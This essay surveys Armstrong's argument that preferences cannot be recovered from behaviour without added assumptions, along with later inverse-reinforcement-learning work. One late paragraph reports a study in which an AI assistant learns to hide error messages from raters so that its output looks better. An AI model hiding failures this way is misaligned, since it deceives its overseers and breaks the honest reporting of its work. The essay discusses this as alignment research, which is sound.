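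This assumption is weaker than it looks. In a footnote to the 18 August post, Armstrong had pointed out that a person might have a preference for eating that depends on hunger, or a constant preference for eating when hungry. The preference changes several times a day under the first description and never under the second. Many beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is in France, also hardly ever change.

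More seriously, the count took the three modules for granted. If observers can redraw the boundaries, they can extend m9 until it has absorbed nearly all of x7 and k2. Those two modules are then just wires that pass information to m9, which does all the processing. The diagram still has the required shape, with one wire labelled "beliefs", the other labelled "preferences" and both feeding the action selector. Armstrong notes that this is almost exactly the indifferent planner of the 2018 paper. Extending the preferences module instead, until only a small part of the action selector remains, gives the greedy and anti-greedy planners.

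Requiring preferences to change slowly doesn't reliably prevent this. The requirement rules out a "preferences" wire that carries every sensor reading, but not one that always carries zero, which changes more slowly than any real preference. Armstrong adds that favoring simplicity makes the problem worse, because assigning everything to the action selector is simpler than specifying where the modules begin and end.

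### Assumptions that somebody has to supply

The 2018 paper's term for the missing ingredient was "normative assumptions". Armstrong now uses the wider term *structural assumptions*, because the tags also cover beliefs and other internal parts. The requirement that two modules feed another is an almost trivial example. For humans, there are much richer ones:

- a certain kind of situation changes people's preferences;
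- a particular piece of behaviour shows a bias;
- sudden changes in preferences go with large personal crises;
- a red face and shouting mean anger.

Each of these assumptions rules out some taggings. The wire that always carries a zero, for instance, would fail the test about personal crises. Armstrong compares the result to a *semantically thick* concept. He wants an understanding of "preferences" so rich that only something clearly a preference can fit it. The assumptions also have to allow for some messiness, or the method could fail because one neuron runs in the wrong direction or two modules share the same memory.

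Armstrong insists that people must add these assumptions explicitly, as they label the examples in supervised learning, because observation gives at most white-box knowledge. An observer can measure how slowly k2 changes, but no measurement can establish that the slow module's contents count as what the robot wants, since that depends on what one means by "wants". But Armstrong draws no rigid line between syntax and semantics, and he expects the number of plausible interpretations to fall steeply as the restrictions accumulate. He doesn't estimate how many restrictions would be needed.

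All of this assumes that some part of the program is the preferences, which a commenter doubted. Preferences might be a function of many parameters, and that function might exist only in the minds of the people watching. For example, suppose a toy cart has two light sensors, each wired to the motor on the opposite side. When a lamp shines on the left, the right wheel turns faster, so the cart steers towards the lamp. Anyone watching would say that the cart wants to reach the light, although no part of it is a desire for light.

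One reply was that the function would just be a tagged model in the onlookers' heads. Another was that every model is in somebody's head, and that an observer infers even the boundary of a black box. Armstrong agreed, as he had in 2019, that preferences are an interpretation, but thought they might still be a natural abstraction once people put some effort into defining them.

I think the objection is right about the cart, so an observer needs a rule that takes the whole algorithm and returns the preferences, rather than a tag for each part. This rule is the function Byrnes had asked about on 18 August. A tag is the special case in which the rule picks out a single part. The general rule needs structural assumptions at least as much as the tags do, because there are many more rules to choose from.

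### How far the 2018 theorems reach

Armstrong cites the 2018 paper as showing that a desired diagram plus simplicity doesn't give good results, but its theorems don't quite establish this. They concern policies, and they allow any planner and reward function that together reproduce the agent's behaviour, even if the agent contains nothing resembling them. But tags have to go on the program the agent actually runs. Armstrong uses diagrams to extend the result from policies to tagged programs and gives no proof.

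Part of the gap is easy to close without the 2018 theorems. Once the observer has the code, "all of it is the action selector" is a very short description, however complicated the code is. No other way of tagging the code can have a much shorter description, and swapping two tags adds almost nothing to a description's length. Simplicity therefore can't strongly favour the right tags.

The greedy planner is harder to carry over to white-box access, because a robot whose code never compares rewards isn't running it. Someone could still label nearly everything in the robot "preferences", but that is a much looser claim than the paper's. White-box access therefore rules out some explanations that fit the behaviour, provided that observers may not invent parts the agent doesn't have.

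A commenter also disputed the claim that the degenerate boundaries are simpler, arguing that dividing a program into modules can shorten it by replacing copied and pasted code with reusable parts. Armstrong answered that the division that shortens a program most is unlikely to be the one that separates preferences from everything else. The commenter then gave the example of a hockey game in which the teams switch sides at the start of the second period. Someone who has described each team's aim separately from its way of playing can update the description very easily. The commenter concluded that if humans find the idea of preferences useful for this sort of prediction, an AI probably will too.

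The hockey game is a good argument for drawing a boundary around something, but it doesn't establish what is inside it. A team that wanted the puck in its own net and was perfectly bad at getting it there would play the same game, and its description would need the same small change when the teams switched sides. Armstrong replied that what is easy for humans, who have a theory of mind, might or might not be simple for a machine without one. He thought the question was worth investigating empirically and referred the commenter to the two scenarios in his earlier post.

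### The optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

Armstrong begins the 18 August post by arguing that any variable that is simple to extract from an agent's behaviour, or policy, will typically be a mixture of preferences, beliefs and biases. On this view, principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most, would produce only mixtures. Otherwise, he reasons, simple methods could separate the three, which the 2018 result rules out.

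This doesn't strictly follow. The result means an observer can't know which component is the preferences, but the components could still be separate, as x7 and k2 were before anyone had tagged them. A few labels may be enough if the components are separate, but labels will help much less if they are mixed. Armstrong's two scenarios differ on roughly this point.

In the optimistic scenario, people label a small number of examples. They might tell the machine that a particular case of anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often don't think of courses of action they have never seen. The machine uses these labels to form rough categories of preference, belief and bias. The examples contain little information themselves, but Armstrong hopes they would help the machine interpret psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. Without the labels, that writing is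 just more behaviour, and one of the simplest explanations of it is that the writers are always rational and their words are moves in a game, like a dishonest politician's speech. Adding the complete policies of every human being would not change this. But once the machine has a basic idea of what a preference is, it can begin to use what people have written about preferences, and learn to recognise lies, metaphors and exaggerations.

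In the pessimistic scenario, a few examples don't teach a machine to tell preferences from biases. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste and has much less in common with racial bias, hindsight bias or the illusion of control, which also differ from one another. Some biases may therefore be more like preferences than like other biases. The brain also reuses its parts, as when the moral preference for purity recycles part of the emotion of disgust. A machine that had learned from a few examples might read a psychology paper and conclude only that a human wrote it, which it could have predicted.

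Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a line attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a concerted war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader would not take this as a literal ranking, but would want to know whether the quotation was genuine, what Herodotus had experienced, and how warfare and human preferences have changed since. To answer those questions, the reader would rely on the same theory of mind that the machine is supposed to learn.

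More intelligence would not solve this. Even AIXI, a theoretical superintelligence that no real computer could run, will misclassify images if its labels are wrong or if it has seen too few ambiguous cases. In the pessimistic scenario, a machine would do well near its labelled examples and make large errors elsewhere. People could correct it, but each correction might only slightly widen the range of cases it handles well.

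Perhaps a machine could copy the part of the brain that humans use to interpret each other, which Armstrong calls the Human Agency Interpreter, but it would have to find that part first. If a few examples and the Wikipedia page on theory of mind were enough to find it, the machine could deduce the rest. But if the interpreter is as entangled as everything else in the brain, there is no principled way to locate it without already having a human theory of mind. In the later comments, Armstrong described this as an informal equivalence, in which if any one of these elements is easy to deduce, they all are. He left open which scenario is true.

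### Comparing what people do with what they approve of

Sammy Martin, commenting on the 18 August post, suggested a way to manage with fewer labels. A machine could observe both what people do and whether they approve of actions it proposes or takes. Martin assumed that the same beliefs and preferences lie behind behavior and approval, but that different biases affect each. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences. Differences between behavior and approval would then be attributed to bias, leaving what they have in common as a better guide to what the person wants.

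As a first test, Martin proposed comparing two existing methods. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour, so it should recover the preferences people reveal by acting. Reinforcement learning from human preferences relies on people's judgements of what a machine does, so it should recover the preferences they state. Any differences between the resulting policies might contain useful information about bias. Martin expected that people would still have to label some biases, and said that how many labels the comparison would save was an empirical question. Armstrong called the comments useful and said he would think them over.

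Some evidence supports the premise that what people do can differ from what they approve of. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann as one reason to think that nobody can, in general, reliably identify rewards from demonstrations. It also cites a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues to show that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. Asking people for feedback is usually easier, and it doesn't require them to perform the task well.

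But approval, like speech, is behaviour, so the 2018 result covers it too. Suppose the cake-eater always takes the cake but approves when a machine serves fruit. They may want fruit and give in to temptation, or they may want cake and approve of fruit because it sounds respectable. Comparing their choices with their approval reveals a conflict, but the machine can't tell which is biased without an assumption about which better reflects what the person wants. A bias that affects both in the same way wouldn't show up in the comparison.

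## 2021 to 2026: what later work adds

In March 2021 Armstrong posted *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a shorter version of the argument against learning preferences from behaviour alone. He wrote that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's whole policy. Working out the preferences therefore requires additional information, which normative assumptions supply.

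### The chocolate auction

Armstrong's example is a person bidding for chocolate. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the chocolate is worth to them. This person values one kind at €40 and the other at €30. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0, and then calls the chocolate "sweet" if it is milk and "sour" if it is dark. The person is prone to anchoring, so hearing 60 raises the bid by €10 and hearing 0 lowers it by €10.

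| The auctioneer says | Bid if the person prefers milk | Bid if the person prefers dark |
|---|---|---|
| 60, sweet | €50 | €40 |
| 0, sweet | €30 | €20 |
| 60, sour | €40 | €50 |
| 0, sour | €20 | €30 |

Suppose the bids are those in the middle column. They have more than one possible explanation. The obvious one is that the person prefers milk chocolate and has an anchoring bias. Another is that the person has no bias but enjoys naming prices close to a number they have just heard, and considers that pleasure worth €10.

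The higher bids for milk have other explanations. Perhaps the person values dark chocolate at €40 and milk at €30, but the word "sweet" adds €10 to their bid and "sour" takes off €10. They then bid €40 for milk and €30 for dark, exactly as if they preferred milk. Or the words may change how much they enjoy eating the chocolate, which would make the €10 part of the preference.

The two explanations for the effect of the number and the three for the effect of the chocolate make six combinations, all of which produce the same four bids. If the observer considers the combinations equally likely, finding the true one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, more bits of information.

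Armstrong argues that even a seemingly easy test, letting the person choose the number, relies on assumptions we hardly notice making, such as that people want money and are fairly good at keeping it. Under those assumptions, someone who likes matching the number would ask for 0, so that they could match it with a low bid. Someone who knows about their anchoring bias would ask for 30 or 40, whichever they meant to bid anyway, and someone who doesn't know about it would pick at random. Without the assumptions, an observer can always attribute one more preference to the rational bidder, such as liking to name their true valuation whenever somebody asks for a number.

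Almost everyone would accept the assumption that nobody cares about being close to a number an auctioneer made up. This assumption separates taste from bias here by cutting the explanations from six to three. That is exactly one bit of information, which no further bid could have supplied.

### How much information is missing

The main objection in the comments was that behaviour also contains a lot of information. Describing people as agents with beliefs and preferences is a simplification that leaves out much of what they do. Armstrong replied that the claim "people are fully rational and always do what they want" explains all human behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

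That reply relies on the conjecture from the 2018 paper and doesn't fully answer the objection. "Prefers milk chocolate and is prone to anchoring" contains far less information than a record of everything the person would ever do. Armstrong's claim is about accounts detailed enough to reproduce the whole policy, and a machine might be able to help someone with a much rougher account.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) wrote the claim as an inequality, H(R, p) > H(π), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. R is the reward function, p is the planner, π is the policy, and H is entropy, which measures the observer's uncertainty. The planner and reward function determine the policy, so the left side equals the right side plus the uncertainty about the planner and reward function that remains once the observer knows the policy. In the auction, that remainder is the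 2.6 bits.

The amount of missing information depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Someone who is 99% sure of the ordinary explanation, and divides the other 1% equally among its five rivals, lacks only about a tenth of a bit. The inequality therefore holds whenever an observer takes more than one explanation seriously, but it doesn't determine how much information is missing. Human observers of the auction already have something like that 99% confidence because of their theory of mind, while a machine has to get it from somebody.

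Gorman and Armstrong say that writing out a complete list of normative assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex. As a shortcut, Armstrong's 2021 post suggests telling a machine that already understands human concepts to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. A commenter pointed out that Armstrong himself understood human concepts, and asked whether he would arrive at the right assumptions that way. Armstrong said no, but expected to get much closer than with other approaches.

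Gorman and Armstrong use a simulated video recommender to illustrate a risk of teaching machines about biases. Every day it picks one of 1,000 videos and tries to get a user to watch to the end. Five numbers describe what the user enjoys, and five more describe which tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on them. The chance that the user finishes a video is e<sup>−a²−b²</sup>, where a is the distance between the video and the user's preferences and b is its distance from their weaknesses.

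A recommender that knows all ten numbers succeeds about 77% of the time, but its users get an average reward of around −2.4, which is worse than if they had done something else. One that always picks the video closest to the user's preferences succeeds only about 46% of the time, but its users get an average reward of around +3. The authors conclude that machines should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour.

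It is hard to see how a machine could follow this advice by watching users. The two distances enter the formula in the same way, so someone could swap the labels "preferences" and "weaknesses" and predict every view just as well. The users are worse off only because the authors stipulated that the first five numbers, and not the other five, count towards their welfare.

### An alien who misreads people

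Rohin Shah questioned whether a theory of mind could be unlearnable for a very intelligent observer. In January 2022 Armstrong responded with *how an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, a story about an alien called aAlice who studies humans. She notices that people say different things depending on whether they are in public or private, and whether they are emotional or calm. Among her own species the emotional, public statements are the sincere ones, so she assumes the same is true of humans. The evidence seems to support her. People often praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also behave servilely towards the powerful, which matches the praise better than the mockery.

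If somebody takes her aside and calmly explains the mistake, she discounts the explanation because people say all sorts of things in private. If they instead make an emotional public speech about it, the speech seems odd because they planned it calmly beforehand. She then correctly concludes that such speeches are insincere, and adding this rule to her theory makes her even harder to correct.

One commenter suggested ignoring what aliens say and watching how they trade or spend energy. Armstrong answered that an alien who studied humans this way might conclude that we don't want to be rich, because we leave so many opportunities for profit unused. To avoid that conclusion, the alien would have to distinguish between not noticing an opportunity, not caring about it, and being unable to plan far enough ahead. Another commenter disputed the supposedly correct answer that calm, private speech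 is closer to a person's real values, saying this wasn't true of them or of many people they knew. This objection weakens the example but supports the argument, since it suggests that humans don't fully agree on the label that aAlice lacks.

A third commenter returned to Byrnes's question about a perfect model of the brain, and argued that people know their own preferences, so the information must be somewhere in the brain. Armstrong granted that seeing inside would make the task easier, because we could identify one part as a pleasure centre and another as involved in retrieving information. We would still need labels, but probably fewer.

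With white-box access, a label that is right for one person's brain should be roughly right for many others, since human brains resemble one another. Labelling behaviour is less efficient, because the same action can come from a taste in one person and a bias in another.

### Learning biases and rewards together

Another commenter thought aAlice's mistake came from forcing people into a fixed template, as a machine does when it assumes everyone is rational apart from some noise. A machine could instead learn the template from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, had already tried this with simulated people whose rewards they knew, so they could check the answers.

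Their demonstrators moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were optimal and others were biased. For example, a myopic demonstrator saw only nearby rewards, and an overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping onto a bad square. Each type also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all. A neural network learned how the demonstrator turned rewards into actions, and the researchers then inferred the rewards from the actions.

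Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. They always assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar grids. This alone wasn't enough, since someone who minimises the opposite reward also plans consistently. In one version they therefore supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. In the other they supplied none, but first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then let it adjust the planner and the rewards together. The score is how much of the available reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards:

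| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal with noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the bias from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn bias and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn bias and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row is the most informative because it shows the gap between predicting what people do and knowing what they want. Without the near-optimal start, the network predicted the demonstrators' actions on new grids better than any other method, for all twelve types of demonstrator. With the optimal demonstrator, for example, it was right 72.4% of the time, against 63.6% with the start. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, which could be measured because the true rewards were known.

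Shah and colleagues were cautious about the successes. With the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, well above either learning method, and they concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network to plan. The results in their appendix are more favorable to learning. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner scored only 71.9%, because it failed badly with some of the noisy ones. These results all come from simple simulated agents, and Shah and colleagues noted that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

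### What the newer theorems assume

Preferences are hard to determine even for people who make no systematic mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026) give a formula for the number of unknowns in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods used in economics and machine learning. If a person faces ten situations with three possible actions in each, 20 independent numbers describe their policy. By the formula, the explanation behind that policy has 321 unknowns: one for how much the person discounts the future, 20 for their rewards and 300 for their beliefs about where each action leads.

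Economists deal with this by assuming that some of the unknowns are already known. For example, professional tennis players presumably want to win the game when they serve, so researchers could infer what players believe about the best direction to serve. Such assumptions can work very well in practice. Rawat and Rust report that a model of travellers' preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But routes are a favourable case, because nearly all travellers want to arrive and they care about few other things, such as traffic and hills.

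According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even if someone acts optimally apart from noise, their behaviour determines their reward function only up to a term that depends on the situation, however much data there is. For example, taking five points from someone when they enter the kitchen and giving the points back when they leave, suitably adjusted for discounting, changes the rewards without changing the best behaviour.

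Noise in a person's choices helps reveal their preferences, because how often they take the second-best option indicates how much worse they consider it. The guarantees in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allow for a person whose behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one, but they exclude people whose choices never vary, such as the cake-eater who always takes the cake.

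Observers don't necessarily need a near-optimal person to learn from. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with several imperfect demonstrators and a declared limit on how much reward each one loses. They keep only the reward functions consistent with every limit. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set, and if the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough, the set comes close to the one an optimal demonstrator would have given.

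The declared limits determine which explanations we can rule out, and we can't infer those limits from the behaviour. If the cake-eater values fruit at 1 and cake at −1, they lose 2 by always taking cake. A declared limit of 0.5 on that loss rules this explanation out, but a limit of 2 rules out nothing. Also, a reward function that gives everything the same value passes every test, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to exclude it.

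Armstrong's observer has the complete policy, but real observers see an agent only in some situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what can be predicted about its behaviour in other situations. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows that 40% of its usual patients do well on the first and 60% on the second. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one internal model that fits all the data, it expects 20% of these patients to do well on the first treatment and 80% on the second. Under another that fits equally well, it expects 80% and 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI uses can't predict its choice.

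The paper proves limits on how far such models can diverge, and shows that knowing something about which variables influence which can narrow those limits. Such knowledge is a small, precise case of what Armstrong calls a structural assumption. The paper also assumes that the observer can see how well the AI is doing by its own standard. It shows that if nothing links the outcome people measure to the goal the AI has actually adopted, they can infer nothing about its choices in new situations.

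### Extending values to new cases

By 2022 Armstrong had left the Future of Humanity Institute for Aligned AI and was working mainly on a related problem, what to do when a concept no longer fits the world. In the September 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he described an AI that gets rewards for pictures. Pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" written on them, and the others have "sad". The face and the word always agree, so it makes no difference which of them earns the reward until the AI can write any word on any picture.

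Armstrong wanted the AI to notice this and propose both goals. Unlabelled pictures in which face and word disagree can reveal the two candidates, but someone still has to choose between them. That choice takes only one bit of information, so the method could save a lot of labelling if the list of candidates stays short. Armstrong strongly believed that the right kind of goal, such as real people being happy, would be easy to find among the candidates, though he had not proved it. Because he still saw no "true essence of human value" to aim at, he thought theory could not show in advance whether alignment would succeed or fail.

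De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, offers another way to learn more from a few labels. Most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom, though few have had a chance to show it. We know this because a scorpion threatens other things they value, such as their health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines infer values from other values in the same way, by calculating how much one outcome changes the probability of another. For example, if catching flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, being vaccinated is worth 20 to her.

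A single utility score would show that Miriam values the vaccine but not why, so it wouldn't help predict what she would think of a different treatment. This is a good reason to want more than a utility function, but a machine would still need a starting point. Miriam's trip to the clinic also fits a wish to catch flu and a belief that vaccines cause it, and a machine that started from that explanation would spread the error to everything else it inferred. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because they wrongly think it is harmless, whereas Armstrong's 2019 agenda would have corrected the mistake.

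### Language models and the optimistic scenario

Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so they are much closer than earlier systems to the machine in Armstrong's optimistic scenario. Developers then add labels by asking people which of two outputs is better. The standard method assumes that these raters usually prefer what is really better for them, which is itself a normative assumption.

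In *When Your AI Deceives You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied raters who see only part of what a system did. In one example, an AI assistant that installs software learns to hide error messages because the raters prefer output without errors. If the developers know what the raters believe when no errors appear, they can sometimes work out what the raters want. In other cases, several reward functions fit every comparison the raters could make, and pursuing the wrong one can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

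Suppose that a language model's judgements about whether a purchase showed a taste or a bias nevertheless came to match people's every time. The model would be an excellent description of human judgement and could replace most of a handwritten list of assumptions. This would favour the optimistic scenario and the commenter who compared theory of mind to recognising cats, but it would not show that the judgements were correct. The next sale can disprove a prediction that the chocolate buyer will bid €50, but it can't establish that the buyer didn't enjoy matching the auctioneer's number. Where people disagree, as Armstrong and his commenter did about private speech, a model could accurately report how many take each side, and its developers would still have to decide whose judgement it should act on.
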